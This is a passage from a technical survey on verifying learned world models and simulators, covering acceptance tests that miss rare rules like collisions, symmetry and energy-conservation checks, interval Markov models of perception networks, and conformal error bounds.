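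Ghosh (2026) argues in *Reduced-Order Models* that reduced-order models had all the parts of a modern world model decades ago, and that learned world models still lack their error bounds. His main example is a system from the early 2010s for cooling a data centre. It summarised about a hundred temperature readings in ten or fewer numbers and predicted how the temperatures would respond to new air-conditioning settings. The certified uncertainty was a few percent within the range of the training measurements and roughly ten percent outside it, with larger errors in some places. The system also had a stated horizon of tens of seconds, beyond which nobody should trust its predictions.

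The older systems are a useful contrast to learned models, but their bounds depended on strong restrictions. Ghosh notes that the cooling model was linear, that engineers had to measure its constants afresh in each building, and that they validated it in only one. No comparable linear model could turn photographs into a list of pedestrians. His article is a position paper by an independent researcher, and some of its citations are unfinished. He suggests having a learned model propose actions and a reduced-order model block those it can't certify. For the car, this might work for braking and tyre temperature, where good physical models exist.

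### Code world models and omitted rules

Delgrange also suggests that a language model could write a new world model as a program whenever the agent meets an unfamiliar environment. A verifier can check that program against the specification, but checking whether it matches the environment requires observations. A common test is to record some transitions and accept the program if it reproduces them all.

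Aguilar Martín's single-author preprint *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (August 2026) examines what this test establishes. It simulates a cart that moves along a line, with a controller that pushes it left or right at each of 80 steps. The cart earns a small reward for staying far to the left and would earn a larger one for staying far to the right, but a wall blocks the way. When the cart hits the wall, it stops there with zero velocity. The faulty world model is the same program without the wall, so it exactly predicts every transition that doesn't involve a collision.

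The acceptance test runs the cart N times with random pushes. If each run independently hits the wall with probability r, the probability that none of them does, and that the faulty model therefore passes, is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

Moving the wall further from the start makes r smaller. The table combines the paper's measured values of r with this formula. The last column shows the average reward that a planner using the faulty model receives in the real environment. The same planner scores 17.77 with the correct model.

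| Wall position | r | Chance that 100 runs all miss the wall | Runs needed to cut this to 5% | Reward with faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3168 | almost 0 | 8 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.0797 | 0.02% | 37 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 32% | 262 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 79% | about 1,250 | 0.94 |

The planner does so badly because it looks for reward wherever the model predicts it. At each step it simulates many sequences of pushes, takes the first push of the best sequence, and plans again. In the faulty model, the cart coasts through the wall to the larger reward, so the planner drives the cart right into the wall and keeps pushing until the episode ends. This happened in all 20 episodes at every wall position, although a random run reaches a distant wall only about once in 400 attempts. With the correct model, the planner went left and never touched the wall.

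A stricter comparison of the recorded transitions doesn't help. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from 0.3 down to a billionth, and the faulty model's chance of passing hardly changed, because it makes no error on runs without a collision. If the sample contains no collisions, every score that depends only on the model's predictions at the sampled inputs is the same for the faulty model and the correct one. The test establishes agreement only on the domain it samples, and the planner uses the model outside that domain. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss from using the faulty model is at most the probability that the planner ever queries it on a transition where the two models differ. This includes imagined transitions, since a false prediction about a place the cart never reaches can still change the plan.

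The same thing happened when language models wrote the programs. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and its smaller version a description that omitted the wall, along with 40 recorded runs. For 20 distinct samples without a collision, all 20 programs left out the wall, passed the test and led the planner into the wall. When the samples did contain collisions, the language models wrote the rule correctly in 105 of 111 attempts for the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop, but in none of 156 attempts when the obstacle was a region in a plane, such as a disc in which a vehicle gets stuck. Better language models may well improve on that last result, but without a collision in the sample they could still only guess that a wall exists.

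Those experiments used the same 40 runs to write the program and to decide whether to accept it. Testing on 40 new runs makes accepting a faulty model less likely, because the wall would have to be absent from all 80 runs. With the wall at position 8, the chance falls from 63 to 40 percent.

The formula follows from elementary probability, so it doesn't depend on the experiments. The size of the damage depends on both the planner and the toy environments, which the author designed with a large reward behind the obstacle. A second planner that used another search method rarely simulated crossing the wall and lost almost nothing, but such a limited search could also miss real rewards. Another remedy is to let the planner mark the place where a prediction failed and reject simulated paths through it. On the cart and the pendulum, one collision was enough at all eleven settings tested. With circular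 obstacles the method sometimes failed, in 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting. Because the method needs a collision to learn from, it is unsuitable where even one is unacceptable, such as a car hitting a pedestrian.

### Why a collision can hide from the test

An error this large couldn't have such a sharp edge if the world and the model both changed gradually. Suppose both are Lipschitz with constant L, so that outputs change at most L times as fast as inputs. If they differ by η at some point, the difference can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance. They must therefore differ by more than a tolerance ε at every input within a distance of

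(η − ε) / 2L

of that point. In the cart example the error at the wall is 4.2 and the tolerance 0.01. With L = 5, the model would be detectably wrong everywhere within about 0.42 of the collision, in position, velocity and push. The error would spread to inputs just short of the wall, and random runs would have a whole region in which to find it. Squeezing the same error into a smaller region requires a larger L.

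A collision has no finite L. A cart whose next step would end just short of the wall keeps its speed, while one that would go slightly further ends the step at rest, and this difference in output stays the same however close the two inputs are. A program that omits the wall can therefore be exactly right up to the point of contact and badly wrong beyond it. Bounding a learned network's constant from its weights does not solve this problem, because the environment must satisfy the bound too. A more detailed simulation that let the bumper compress over a few centimetres would make L finite, but so large that the detectable region might be tiny. Rules that change the dynamics without a jump, such as a motor reaching its maximum force, do have a finite L.

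Even where the Lipschitz argument applies, its assurance may cover few of the inputs that a planner queries. Aguilar Martín calculated that, in the region that random runs sample well, the cart's acceptance test could rule out an error of 4.2 for any world and model with L up to 5.77. Only 1.9 percent of the misled planner's queries fell in that region.

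## Symmetries and conservation laws as checks on learned simulators

The cart simulator that lacked a wall passed its test whenever no recorded run reached the wall. Some physical laws hold everywhere, so an engineer can check a simulator against them on any input, recorded or not. Energy doesn't appear from nowhere, and on level ice a puck slides north the same way it slides east. Neither law determines where the puck will stop, but a simulator that breaks either one is wrong, and the engineer can discover this by running the simulator without a reference model.

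### Symmetry of a distribution

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the rules of a system unchanged, such as rotating an ice rink about its centre. We write g · x for the state x after the transformation g. A deterministic simulator f is equivariant if f(g · x) = g · f(x), meaning that rotating the puck and then simulating gives the same result as simulating and then rotating.

For a stochastic map k, the natural requirement is about distributions. Cornish calls k stochastically equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output distribution in the same way:

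k(g · B | g · x) = k(B | x), for each set B of possible outputs.

A stricter condition, applied to each sample, requires a simulator that computes f(x, U) from a noise source U to satisfy f(g · x, u) = g · f(x, u) for every noise value u.

Suppose the ice vibrates, and the simulator adds a random displacement U to the position of a resting puck. If U = (0.1, 0), a puck at (3, 0) moves to (3.1, 0). Rotating the rink by 90 degrees puts the puck at (0, 3), and the same U moves it to (0.1, 3) instead of the rotated output, (0, 3.1). The simulator therefore fails the stricter condition, which requires the output to rotate correctly for each fixed U. But if U has a normal distribution that rotation leaves unchanged, the distribution of the puck's new position rotates with the rink, so the simulator is stochastically equivariant. A tester who compared outputs using the same random seed for both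 inputs would wrongly reject it.

The symmetry must also hold in the real system. Street traffic, for example, is not mirror-symmetric, because vehicles keep to one side of the road.

### Conserved in every outcome, or on average

Let O(x) be the energy of state x, and let x′ be the simulator's next state. Conservation can mean two things:

- In every outcome: O(x′) = O(x) with probability 1, from every x.
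- On average: E[O(x′) | x] = O(x), from every x.

A simulator that adds or removes one joule at each step with equal probability meets only the second condition. Its energy has a standard deviation of 10 joules after 100 steps and 100 joules after 10,000 steps.

Baez and Fong (2012), in *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes*, give a condition that rules out such random walks. For a bounded quantity O, conservation in every outcome is equivalent to the averages of both O and O² staying constant from every starting distribution. When one can start from a single state x, the reason fits on one line:

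E[(O(x′) − O(x))² | x] = E[O(x′)² | x] − 2 · O(x) · E[O(x′) | x] + O(x)².

If the averages of O and O² don't change, the right-hand side is O(x)² − 2 · O(x)² + O(x)² = 0. A squared difference can average zero only if the difference is zero with probability 1. Baez and Fong use a three-state example to show that a constant average of O doesn't guarantee that O is conserved. O equals 0, 1 and 2 in the three states, and the system starts in the middle state and jumps to either outer state at the same rate. The average of O stays at 1, but the average of O² rises from 1 towards 2.

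The condition must cover every starting distribution because the mean and variance of a gas's energy stay constant when it is in equilibrium with a heat bath, even though the energy itself keeps fluctuating. A tester should therefore compare the energy before and after within each run, not just statistics pooled over many runs.

Noether's original theorem derives conserved quantities from symmetries, but only for systems whose equations have a particular form. In the Markov version, the "symmetry" is an algebraic relation between a quantity O and the dynamics. The textbook *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012) explains that this relation requires O to have the same value in any two states the system can move between.

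Rotational symmetry and conservation of kinetic energy don't imply each other, so engineers have to test them separately. The map x → 0.99x commutes with every rotation, but if x is the puck's velocity, each step removes about 2 percent of the kinetic energy, and 100 steps remove 87 percent. A map that turns every velocity due north without changing the speed conserves kinetic energy but is not rotationally equivariant.

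### Running the tests

A symmetry test uses the simulator as its own reference:

1. Choose a state x and a transformation g.
2. Run the simulator many times on x, and apply g to the outputs.
3. Run it many times on g · x, with fresh noise.
4. Compare the two samples with a two-sample test, such as the kernel or classifier test described earlier.

Suppose the real system has the symmetry, and the two distributions are a total variation distance d apart. By the triangle inequality, the simulator's errors at x and g · x add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. As with other two-sample tests, failing to find a difference doesn't bound the error from above.

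To test whether a quantity O is conserved, one calculates it before and after each step. Suppose the real system never changes O by more than δ, but the simulator changes it by more than δ with probability p. The total variation distance between their distributions is then at least p, because a change that large has probability zero under the real system and p under the simulator.

The tolerance δ has to allow for numerical error, since even the exact equations gain or lose a little energy when a computer solves them in finite steps. *EquiFiLM* (2026) distinguishes oscillation in the energy from drift in its mean. In a simulation of isolated atoms lasting 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the total energy oscillated within a band 0.18 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom wide, but its mean moved by at most 0.01 meV. The size of the time step caused the oscillation, so only the movement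 of the mean counted as drift. A random walk in energy may have no mean drift, so a tester should also repeat the run and check whether the spread between runs keeps growing.

Numerical error also limits what a test can detect. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) examines Acrobot, a widely used simulation of a two-link pendulum. With its standard time step of 0.2 seconds, the correct simulator's energy drifted by 0.36 percent, and the paper's energy test couldn't locate even a 30 percent error in the mass of one link. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to 0.0004 percent and the test located errors of 0.1 percent.

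### Energy that enters or leaves

A car with a mass of 1,500 kilograms has 300 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 20 metres per second and none after it stops. A simulator that conserved this energy would have no working brakes. The law to check is a balance:

final energy − initial energy = energy supplied − energy removed.

If the simulator records the heat that goes into the brakes, tyres and air, the two sides should agree to within the numerical error plus the uncertainty in those heat flows. A large energy exchange doesn't in itself justify a looser tolerance. If engineers know the heat to within 5 percent, the tolerance is 15 kilojoules. An error within that tolerance can still matter, because a car with 15 kilojoules of kinetic energy left is moving at 4.5 metres per second. A simulator that doesn't record heat allows only a one-sided check, for example that a car coasting on a level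 road in still air never speeds up.

Other quantities can leave through a boundary. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (Huang and Greenberg, 2025) simulates water in a closed basin, where an eastward wave hits the wall and comes back westward. The Earth, which the simulation doesn't include, absorbs the change in the water's momentum, so for this system the paper enforces conservation of mass but not of momentum.

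For a system in contact with a heat bath, *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) warns against using constant energy as the only test. One can instead check that the system's energy plus the heat it has given to the bath stays constant.

### Force models that heat water

The clearest evidence on conservation comes from chemistry, where networks predict the forces on atoms. A conservative model predicts a potential energy V and computes the forces as its negative gradient, F = −∇V. Such forces do no net work around a closed loop. A direct model predicts the forces without computing V, which makes it two to three times faster to run, but its forces are not guaranteed to be the negative gradient of any energy function.

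Suppose a particle circles a centre that attracts it with a force kr at distance r, and a faulty model adds a sideways force of 0.01kr in the direction of motion. The force is wrong by only 1 percent, but the error adds 6.3 percent to the particle's energy on every orbit, so the energy doubles in about eleven orbits.

One can detect such forces without running a simulation. If the forces come from an energy, their Jacobian J (the matrix of derivatives of each force component with respect to each coordinate) is symmetric. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure the asymmetry by

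λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

which is 0 for conservative forces and 0.01 for the circling particle. On water, they found 0.004 for a direct model they had trained themselves and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose model.

These small asymmetries had large effects. In a simulation of isolated water, which should stay near its starting temperature, the paper's own direct model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, and ORB heated it about ten times as fast. The direct model's conservative counterpart kept the temperature steady, although the direct model's average force error was only about 30 percent higher.

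Adding a thermostat, an algorithm that pushes the temperature back to its target, only partly solves the problem. A strong thermostat acting on each atom kept the average temperature within about half a degree of the target, but it slowed the diffusion of water molecules by a factor of five, which more than cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. With ORB, a gentler thermostat that controlled only the total kinetic energy held the average within 1 degree of the 300-kelvin target. But the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold, errors that a check on the average temperature would not detect.

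Bigi and colleagues recommend using both direct and conservative forces. A single network predicts direct forces at most steps and applies a correction from conservative forces every eighth step. This gave nearly the same results as a fully conservative model and ran only about 20 percent slower than using direct forces alone.

Several later models derive their forces from an energy and drift far less. In *UBio-MolFM* (2026), the total energy of a simulation drifted by at most 0.4 percent of the kinetic energy per nanosecond. At room temperature, that corresponds to at most about 1.2 degrees. The direct water model would heat by some 7,000 degrees in the same time if its initial heating rate continued. *MolCryst-MLIPs* (2026) reports cumulative drifts in the 10⁻⁷ range over 25 picoseconds for nine models of molecular crystals.

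A simulation can fail to conserve energy even when its forces are derived from an energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested a network that considered only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When one neighbour replaced another, the predicted energy surface changed abruptly, and the simulation failed to conserve energy. Smoothing the neighbour list fixed this. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), the main factor was how fully the network had been trained. In simulations of silicon, the energy drifted by thousandths of a meV per atom per picosecond with a finished model, and by more than a hundred times as much with an unfinished copy. The two findings are compatible because *ALIGNN 2.0* compared ways of smoothing a distance cut-off and did not test abrupt changes of neighbours.

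### Accurate trajectories and changed laws

Low prediction error doesn't imply conservation in other simulators either. Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, trained diffusion models on a thrown object, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Each model generated one second of motion in 200 steps, with a correction towards constant energy at each step:

| System | Mean squared error of rollout | Energy variation, true | Energy variation, generated | Ratio |
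|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown object | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

Variation here means the standard deviation of the energy within a trajectory. The ratios exaggerate the violation because the true energy is exactly constant, so the third column is only numerical error. Calculating the true trajectories more precisely would have made the ratios larger without any change to the diffusion models. The pendulums' starting energies covered a range of about 14 units, so a variation of 0.023 is less than 0.2 percent of that range. The study shows that these models violate conservation of energy even with a correction, but it was a course project with one random seed per condition, and it doesn't report how the violation grows over time.

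The correction relied on energy functions that other networks had learned. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network with the sole goal of finding some quantity that stays constant along each trajectory. Its output for the pendulum and the spring had almost no correlation with energy. A system can have many conserved quantities, so someone usually has to specify which law to check.

A simulator that obeys conservation laws can also respond wrongly when the physical law changes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained simulators of three bodies under attractive gravity. They ran the simulators for 2,000 steps, 100 times the training horizon, and separately tested their predictions of motion under repulsive gravity. Some simulators derived the motion from a learned energy. Some were "factored", meaning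 they were built so that the force was proportional to the gravitational constant G, and reversing the sign of G reversed the force.

| Simulator | Relative energy error after 2,000 steps | Follows repulsive gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither structure | over 10,000 | no |
| Learned energy only | 3.9 | no |
| Factored force only | over 10,000 | yes |
| Both | 1.7 | yes |

Each structure therefore solved only one of the two problems. But an energy error of 170 percent is large for a simulator described as "stable." The simulators with a learned energy approximately conserve that energy, which may differ from the true energy. Over 100 steps, a standard alternative without this structure had one fifth of the energy error, although it later diverged.

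More training data didn't help the unfactored model predict the reversed law, and its error rose from 0.76 with 32 attractive trajectories to 2.67 with 512. Factoring can also introduce errors. When the true force depended on G², a model that assumed the force was proportional to G fitted the training data well but wrongly predicted that the force would reverse, a mistake that its accuracy on attractive gravity didn't reveal.

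### Fluids, weather and video

Huang and Greenberg trained networks on 50 simulations of waves in a closed basin, a simpler version of the problem of learning to simulate weather. Some networks kept the total mass of water fixed, and some were equivariant under rotations and reflections of the grid.

| Built-in constraint | Error after 1 hour | Error after 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | diverged |
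| Mass | 0.10 | diverged |
| Rotations and reflections | 0.045 | diverged |
| Both | 0.032 | 0.14 |

"Diverged" means that at least some of the 20 test runs went to infinity. Conserving mass evidently doesn't prevent this, because the network can add water without limit in one place if it removes the same amount elsewhere.

Huang and Greenberg also predicted measured ocean currents, this time constraining the network to conserve momentum as well. Twelve hours ahead, the correlation with the measurements was 0.45 for the constrained network and 0.01 for the unconstrained one. The constraints helped but didn't produce a good forecast, since the constrained network's correlation was only 0.11 at five days. Huang and Greenberg expect constraints to matter most for long horizons, such as seasonal forecasts and climate projections, though they didn't test a full weather model. Checking conservation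 in such a model would be harder, because the atmosphere exchanges heat with space and water with the sea. The total mass of dry air is easier to check, since very little enters or leaves.

The available scores for video models mostly measure whether motion looks physically plausible. Wang and colleagues cite a best score of 22 percent on the hard part of VideoPhy-2, a test of physical common sense, and report that no model scores above 3.3 out of 5 on a newer benchmark, PhyGround. VideoPhy-2 dates from 2025, and the newest generators may do better.

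Neither score tests a conservation law, which would require the mass and velocity of each object. A single frame shows positions but not velocities. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic videos, an image network that processed each frame separately had an error of 0.62 when predicting motion under the reversed law. Estimating velocity from the differences between frames reduced the error to 0.096. They also tested V-JEPA 2, a video model that can predict what follows an action. When the input specified no action, its predictions were no better than repeating the last frame.

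Some checks on video need less information. Wang and colleagues used footage to estimate how fast a system lost energy to friction. When they played the footage backwards, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for friction. The same method could flag a generated video in which a rolling ball speeds up on level ground.

### Building a law in

Engineers can design a simulator so that it can't break a given law. For mechanical systems, a network can learn a Hamiltonian, an energy function H(q, p) of positions q and momenta p, and derive the motion from Hamilton's equations:

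dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The rate of change of H is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0. A symplectic integrator, a numerical stepping method that preserves the geometry of these equations, keeps a quantity close to H nearly constant if the steps are small and the motion stays bounded. This structure is wrong for a braking car unless engineers add a component for friction. When Wang and colleagues added friction and matching random noise, a simulated gas reached the correct temperature, which a purely conserving model could not do.

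Another method is to correct the network's output. Suppose a network predicts that the water depth in three equal cells will change by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 metres. The average change is 0.1, and subtracting it from each gives 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the total amount of water stays the same, although the prediction can still put water in the wrong cells. Huang and Greenberg use this correction for mass.

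Penalising violations during training is weaker than either method. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained 84 networks to simulate Acrobot with various penalties for breaking its physical constraints. No penalty made long predictions more accurate, and the largest cut the number of accurate steps from about 46 to about 9. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a strong energy penalty reduced drift over the first 100 steps but didn't stop the simulator from diverging later.

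Cornish shows how to convert an arbitrary network into an equivariant one. For an input x, the procedure draws a random transformation G, runs the network on G⁻¹ · x to get Y, and returns G · Y. Any distribution for G works if it is equivariant, meaning that transforming x transforms the distribution of G in the same way. For rotations, one can draw G uniformly. Translations have no uniform distribution, so one can instead subtract the centre of a set of points before running the network and add it back afterwards.

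Suppose a pedestrian walks straight towards a bollard, and a network always predicts a step of one metre to the right. The situation has a mirror symmetry, with two transformations: do nothing, or swap left and right. Older methods average the results over both:

½ · (+1) + ½ · (−1) = 0.

This answer is symmetric, but the pedestrian now walks into the bollard. Cornish's procedure instead returns +1 or −1, each with probability ½, so the distribution is symmetric and every sample avoids the bollard. The procedure also runs the network only once, whereas averaging runs it once for each transformation. However, if real pedestrians prefer to pass on the right, the symmetry doesn't hold and the original network may have been better.

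In tests on synthetic tasks such as inverting a matrix, Cornish found that a version that learns which transformations to draw did as well as or better than the alternatives. Drawing rotations uniformly was among the worst methods. He describes these results as a proof of concept. The tests measured averaged predictions, so they don't establish how well the method works for a simulator that returns random samples.

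Sampling also preserves conservation laws, which averaging can break. If the network conserves energy in every outcome and the transformation doesn't change energy, the network symmetrised by sampling conserves it too. Averaging two velocities of 1 metre per second at right angles, for example, gives a speed of 0.71 metres per second and so half the kinetic energy.

Components that each obey a law can also break it when engineers blend them. Suppose a simulation uses a cheap energy model V₁ in some regions and an accurate one V₂ in others, with a switch s that varies between 0 and 1. The forces that match the blended energy sV₁ + (1 − s)V₂ are

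sF₁ + (1 − s)F₂ − (V₁ − V₂)∇s.

Blending the forces directly leaves out the last term, so the result generally doesn't conserve energy. *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that blending forces also violates conservation of momentum, and recommends blending the energies instead.

### Passing every check and still being wrong

A simulator can pass symmetry and conservation checks and still be wrong. For example, a simulator in which nothing ever moves conserves energy, momentum and mass, and it commutes with every rotation. More plausible simulators can also pass despite their errors. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) compares two deliberately faulty models of a pair of atoms. The models had identical force errors, but they scored differently on a test of consistency between force and energy. The model with the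 wrong energy and forces that matched it got a perfect score of 1.00, while the model with exactly the right energy and forces that didn't match it got 0.43.

The missing wall is a harder case. A simulated cart that coasts through the wall keeps its kinetic energy, while a real cart loses it on impact, so a naive energy check would favour the faulty simulator.

Defenders of these tests can reply that they take little compute and need no ground truth, and that a failure is conclusive if the law applies. The tests can also help identify the fault. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael put 15 faults into simulators of Acrobot and a robot arm, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, and checked known constraints on the outputs. Without measurement noise, the checks found all 15 faults, identified which constraint each had broken, and flagged neither of two correct simulators. General two-sample tests found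 between 10 and 12 of the faults when the simulators being compared started from different states, and each test rejected a correct simulator only because its random seed differed. With slight measurement noise, the constraint checks found 12 of the 15 faults.

When both simulators could start from identical states, simply comparing their outputs also found every fault, even with noise, but couldn't identify which constraint was broken. The physical checks are therefore mainly useful for diagnosing faults when a working reference exists and for detecting them when there is none. Someone must supply the constraints, and Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael stress that passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient.

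The reply is strongest for a simulator used inside a planner. An engineer can check every simulated trajectory, including those far from any recorded data, and discard a plan in which a coasting car gains speed. But the trajectories that pass the check, which the planner then searches, still include the one that goes through the wall missing from the simulator.

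## Replacing a network by a set of stochastic maps

Passing such checks doesn't determine what a network will do on its next input. An engineer who can't trust any single stochastic map to describe the network can replace the network with a set of maps and verify the world model for every map in the set. The proof then only requires that the network belong to the set, which engineers usually establish from test data with a stated confidence. The set is a sound abstraction of the network if it contains the network, but the evidence that it does is statistical.

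### Intervals and credal sets

Suppose a detector reports an obstacle with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 in each camera frame, and the car gets two frames before it is too late to brake. If the detector reports the obstacle in the first frame, the car always stops in time. If it reports the obstacle only in the second, the car stops in time with probability 0.8.

| Current state | Next state | Probability |
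|---|---|---|
| First frame | Stopped | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| First frame | Second frame | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Second frame | Stopped | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Second frame | Crashed | 0.24 to 0.28 |

A model checker works backwards from the crash. At the second frame, the chance of a crash is at most 0.28, and the car reaches that frame with probability at most 0.10, so the overall chance of a crash is at most 0.028. The other ends of the intervals give a lower bound of 0.012. Both bounds hold for every detector whose probabilities stay within the intervals, including one that performs better in the first frame than in the second.

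This is a small interval Markov decision process (IMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. In verification, the actions often represent anything that has no known probability, such as the car's exact position within a range. An IMDP replaces each probability with an interval, and the model checker finds the worst case over all actions and all probabilities that lie in the intervals and sum to 1.

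The next-state distributions that an IMDP permits for a given state and action form a credal set, a set of probability distributions any of which may be the true one. Credal sets are usually convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. They can also be defined without intervals, for example as all distributions within a given total variation distance of a reference model.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

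Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's sideways position and heading from a camera image, and a controller then steers left, right or straight on. They replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each answer for each true state. Their test set had 11,108 images. The counts for heading, with the resulting probabilities, are:

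| Actual heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The size of this table doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network. Combined with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, the table forms a system that a model checker can analyse in a fraction of a second. For a plane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the published model implies a 0.9 percent chance of leaving the taxiway within three control decisions and a 1.7 percent chance of turning more than 35 degrees.

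Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which rejects images on which the network's internal values suggest an error. The guard rejected 18 percent of the images, and TaxiNet was more accurate on the rest. With the guard, the two probabilities fall to about 0.4 and 0.8 percent. The system takes a new picture after each rejection and gives up after ten in a row. In the model, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But the model treats successive pictures as independent, and if fog causes one rejection, it will probably cause the next.

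Replacing each probability in this single stochastic map with a confidence interval gives a set of maps. For instance, the 1,017 correct answers out of 1,972 right-heading images give an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.54. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool that turns the counts into an interval for the system-level probability, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent. The tool couldn't handle more than three control decisions within two hours.

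The model omits any transition that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 left-heading images received the label "right", but this shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 0.14 percent. The omission matters because, in this model, a plane that is heading left but is classified as on the centre line and heading right will steer further left and exceed the limit. The analysis also assumes that the test images are independent draws from the distribution the plane will encounter in operation.

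### Conservative models of a braking detector

A confidence interval for each row of a confusion matrix covers only the row's average. If a row stands for all distances between 30 and 40 metres, the detector may do much better at one end than at the other. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for this when they build an IMDP for automatic braking:

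1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bins.
2. In each bin, count how often the detector reports the obstacle, and calculate a confidence interval for the average detection probability. The permitted error is shared among the bins, so 95 percent confidence in a model with 20 bins takes 99.75 percent confidence in each.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

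In their synthetic example, the detection probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. With plenty of data, step 2 gives a narrow interval around 0.5, and step 3 widens it to about 0.26 to 0.74. With a bin one metre wide, step 3 would widen the interval by only 0.025 on each side, but the bin would contain about a tenth of the data, so the interval from step 2 would be wider.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the stated confidence, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies in the range the model checker returns. The theorem assumes that the fitted curve doesn't understate the change within any bin. They don't prove this assumption but report that it largely held in their case studies.

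They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a parked car as the obstacle. They built the model from 181,000 frames, recorded during 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. In 500 separate braking runs, which started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, giving a 95 percent interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the chance of a crash. The range calculated from the model contained this interval for every bin width. Without step 3, the range was right only for narrow bins. A model that used single estimates instead of intervals was wrong at every bin width.

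The comparison is good evidence that both the intervals and the widening are needed. The intervals are probably still too narrow, because step 2 treats frames as independent even though each approach supplied about 360 consecutive frames of the same scene.

### Moving to a new environment

Such a set may not describe the detector outside the environment where engineers tested it. It also describes only one trained version of the network, since retraining with a new seed can produce a network outside the set. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) addresses the first problem with a check on data from a new environment.

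They guarantee that every system in the IMDP succeeds with at least a certain probability and, with a certain confidence based on the original data, that the IMDP contains the real system. For the new environment, they start from a uniform prior over the network's output probabilities in each state, update it on the new data, and calculate the posterior probability that the true values lie within the old intervals. Suppose the interval for detection was 0.90 to 0.95, and the detector finds the obstacle in 50 of 60 frames from the new environment. The posterior probability that the true detection rate lies in that interval is then about 4 percent.

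One test of this method used a simulated agent that steers towards a waypoint from noisy estimates of its position. The area was divided into 576 tiles, with 200 estimates taken in each. The IMDP guaranteed a success rate of at least 58 percent, and every run succeeded. On four new datasets from the same environment, the reported confidence that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. On ten datasets with a large constant error added to the estimates, the confidence was zero, and the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent.

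The separation is clear, but Peper and colleagues left smaller shifts out of the experiment because they couldn't tell whether those environments still belonged to the model. Gradual changes are probably the more common problem in practice. The reported confidence is also a median over tiles, so up to half of the tiles may have a lower one. The safety guarantee carries over only if every tile fits. If each of the 576 tiles independently had a 99 percent chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be 0.3 percent. The median is therefore a useful warning signal, but it doesn't measure confidence that the guarantee holds.

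The second test was Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top. A network estimates the car's position from images. The IMDP gave a success probability of at least 0.9991 from some starting points, but the reported examples start on the final slope with the car already at or near top speed.

### Conformal error sets

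Conformal prediction gives a set of possible errors without estimating any probabilities. Suppose an engineer measures the error of a position estimate in 99 test cases. If the next case is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so with probability at least 0.95 that error is no larger than the 95th smallest measured error. The engineer can then replace the network with a component that may return any estimate within that distance of the truth.

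This works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. In a closed loop, successive errors are not exchangeable. An estimate that is ten centimetres off changes how the controller steers, which changes the next image and therefore the next error. A new controller also leads the car into different situations from those in the calibration data.

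One repair is to calibrate each time step separately, across many runs, and divide the permitted failure probability equally among the steps. If a run has 90 steps and the total is 5 percent, each step is allowed 0.056 percent. With fewer than 1,799 calibration runs, the method can't give a finite bound at that level.

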